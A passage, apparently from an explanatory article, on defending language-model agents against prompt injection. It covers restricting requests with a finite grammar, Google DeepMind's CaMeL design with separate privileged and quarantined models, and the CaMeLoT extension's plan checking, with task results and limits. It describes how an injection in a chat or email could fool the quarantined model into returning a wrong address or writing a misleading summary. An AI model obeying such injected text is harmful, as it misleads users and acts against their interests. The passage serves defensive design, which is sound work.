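date     = one of the next 365 dates, such as "2027-01-14"
time     = one of 48 half-hours, such as "14:30"
number   = four digits
```

A program can check a message against this grammar one character at a time. It accepts "Cancel meeting 4821." because the grammar allows each character at that point and the message ends where the sentence does. If the sender adds "Then email me the guest list", the program rejects the message at the first character after the full stop. The grammar has no repetition, so every permitted sentence has a limited length and a finite-state machine can recognise them all. The check is exact, and an attacker who knows the grammar can use it only to write valid requests.

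The grammar permits about 182 million sentences:

- 2 × 200 × 365 × 48 = 7,008,000 bookings
- 10,000 × 365 × 48 = 175,200,000 changes
- 10,000 cancellations

Choosing one of the inputs the grammar accepts conveys only about 27 bits, roughly as much as an eight-digit order number. The designer uses staff numbers instead of names because, if employees can choose how their names appear, someone could put an instruction in a name, and the grammar would accept it.

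People who use the assistant lose a lot:

- They can't explain why they need a change or how urgent it is.
- They can't be vague, for example by asking for "some time after lunch next week".
- A typo or a different word order causes a rejection, and so does any other language.
- They can't forward an email or attach an agenda.
- They can't ask for anything that the designer didn't think of.

A form with menus would avoid most of the rejections, but then the application probably wouldn't need a language model, because ordinary code can cancel the meeting once the program has recognised a cancellation and its number.

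The grammar also doesn't show whether the sender is allowed to cancel meeting 4821. A stranger can write a valid request to cancel someone else's meeting, so the calendar still has to check permissions.

### Limiting what happens after the model reads the text

An assistant that summarises email can't use such a grammar, but its designer can restrict what the text can affect. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this with two language models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends the design.

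Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send Bob the time of a meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The first model, called the privileged model, reads the user's request but not the chat. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python: read the chat, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. An ordinary program called an interpreter runs the plan and fetches the chat.
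3. The second model, called the quarantined model, reads the chat and returns an address. It has no tools and can't change the plan.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a security policy to the labelled values.

An injection in the chat may fool the quarantined model, but it can't add a step to the plan. At most, it can make the model return the wrong address. A policy that accepts only addresses from trusted sources would then block the message, however persuasive the injection was, because the policy is ordinary code that doesn't read the text.

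The same policy blocks the message even when the chat contains Bob's real address, because that address also comes from an untrusted source. The user would have to supply the address or keep it in a trusted address book. CaMeL is also a poor fit for a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the privileged model can't plan the steps without reading the email.

Using Claude Haiku 4.5, Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, and it completed 49. In both CaMeL and their own system, the plans for 22 tasks didn't accomplish what the user wanted, though stronger models would probably write better plans. Another 17 tasks broke the security policies in both systems, which a better planner would not necessarily fix. They did not report how many tasks the agent would have completed without either system, so the results don't show how much of the loss is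 due to the defence.

Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. It converts the plan into a finite-state machine and uses a program called a model checker to test it against rules about the order of events. For example, a rule can require that a person approve the action before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and can try again. The check covers every path through the plan, including some that would never occur, so it can reject a safe plan. CaMeLoT completed 51 of the same 97 tasks.

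CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A language model proposes them, but only by filling in one of ten fixed forms, such as "tool B may run only after tool A". Ordinary code rejects any proposal that names an unknown tool or doesn't fit a form, and writes formal rules from the rest. The forms are a small grammar like the one for calendar requests, applied to a model's output.

These checks depend on correct policies and on code that enforces them as written. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that even the restricted form of Python keeps features that make strong guarantees about information flow difficult. The design also gives little protection when an attacker targets the answer itself. For example, if a user asks for a summary of an email, the email could make the quarantined model write a false summary that misleads the user without any tool call breaking a policy.
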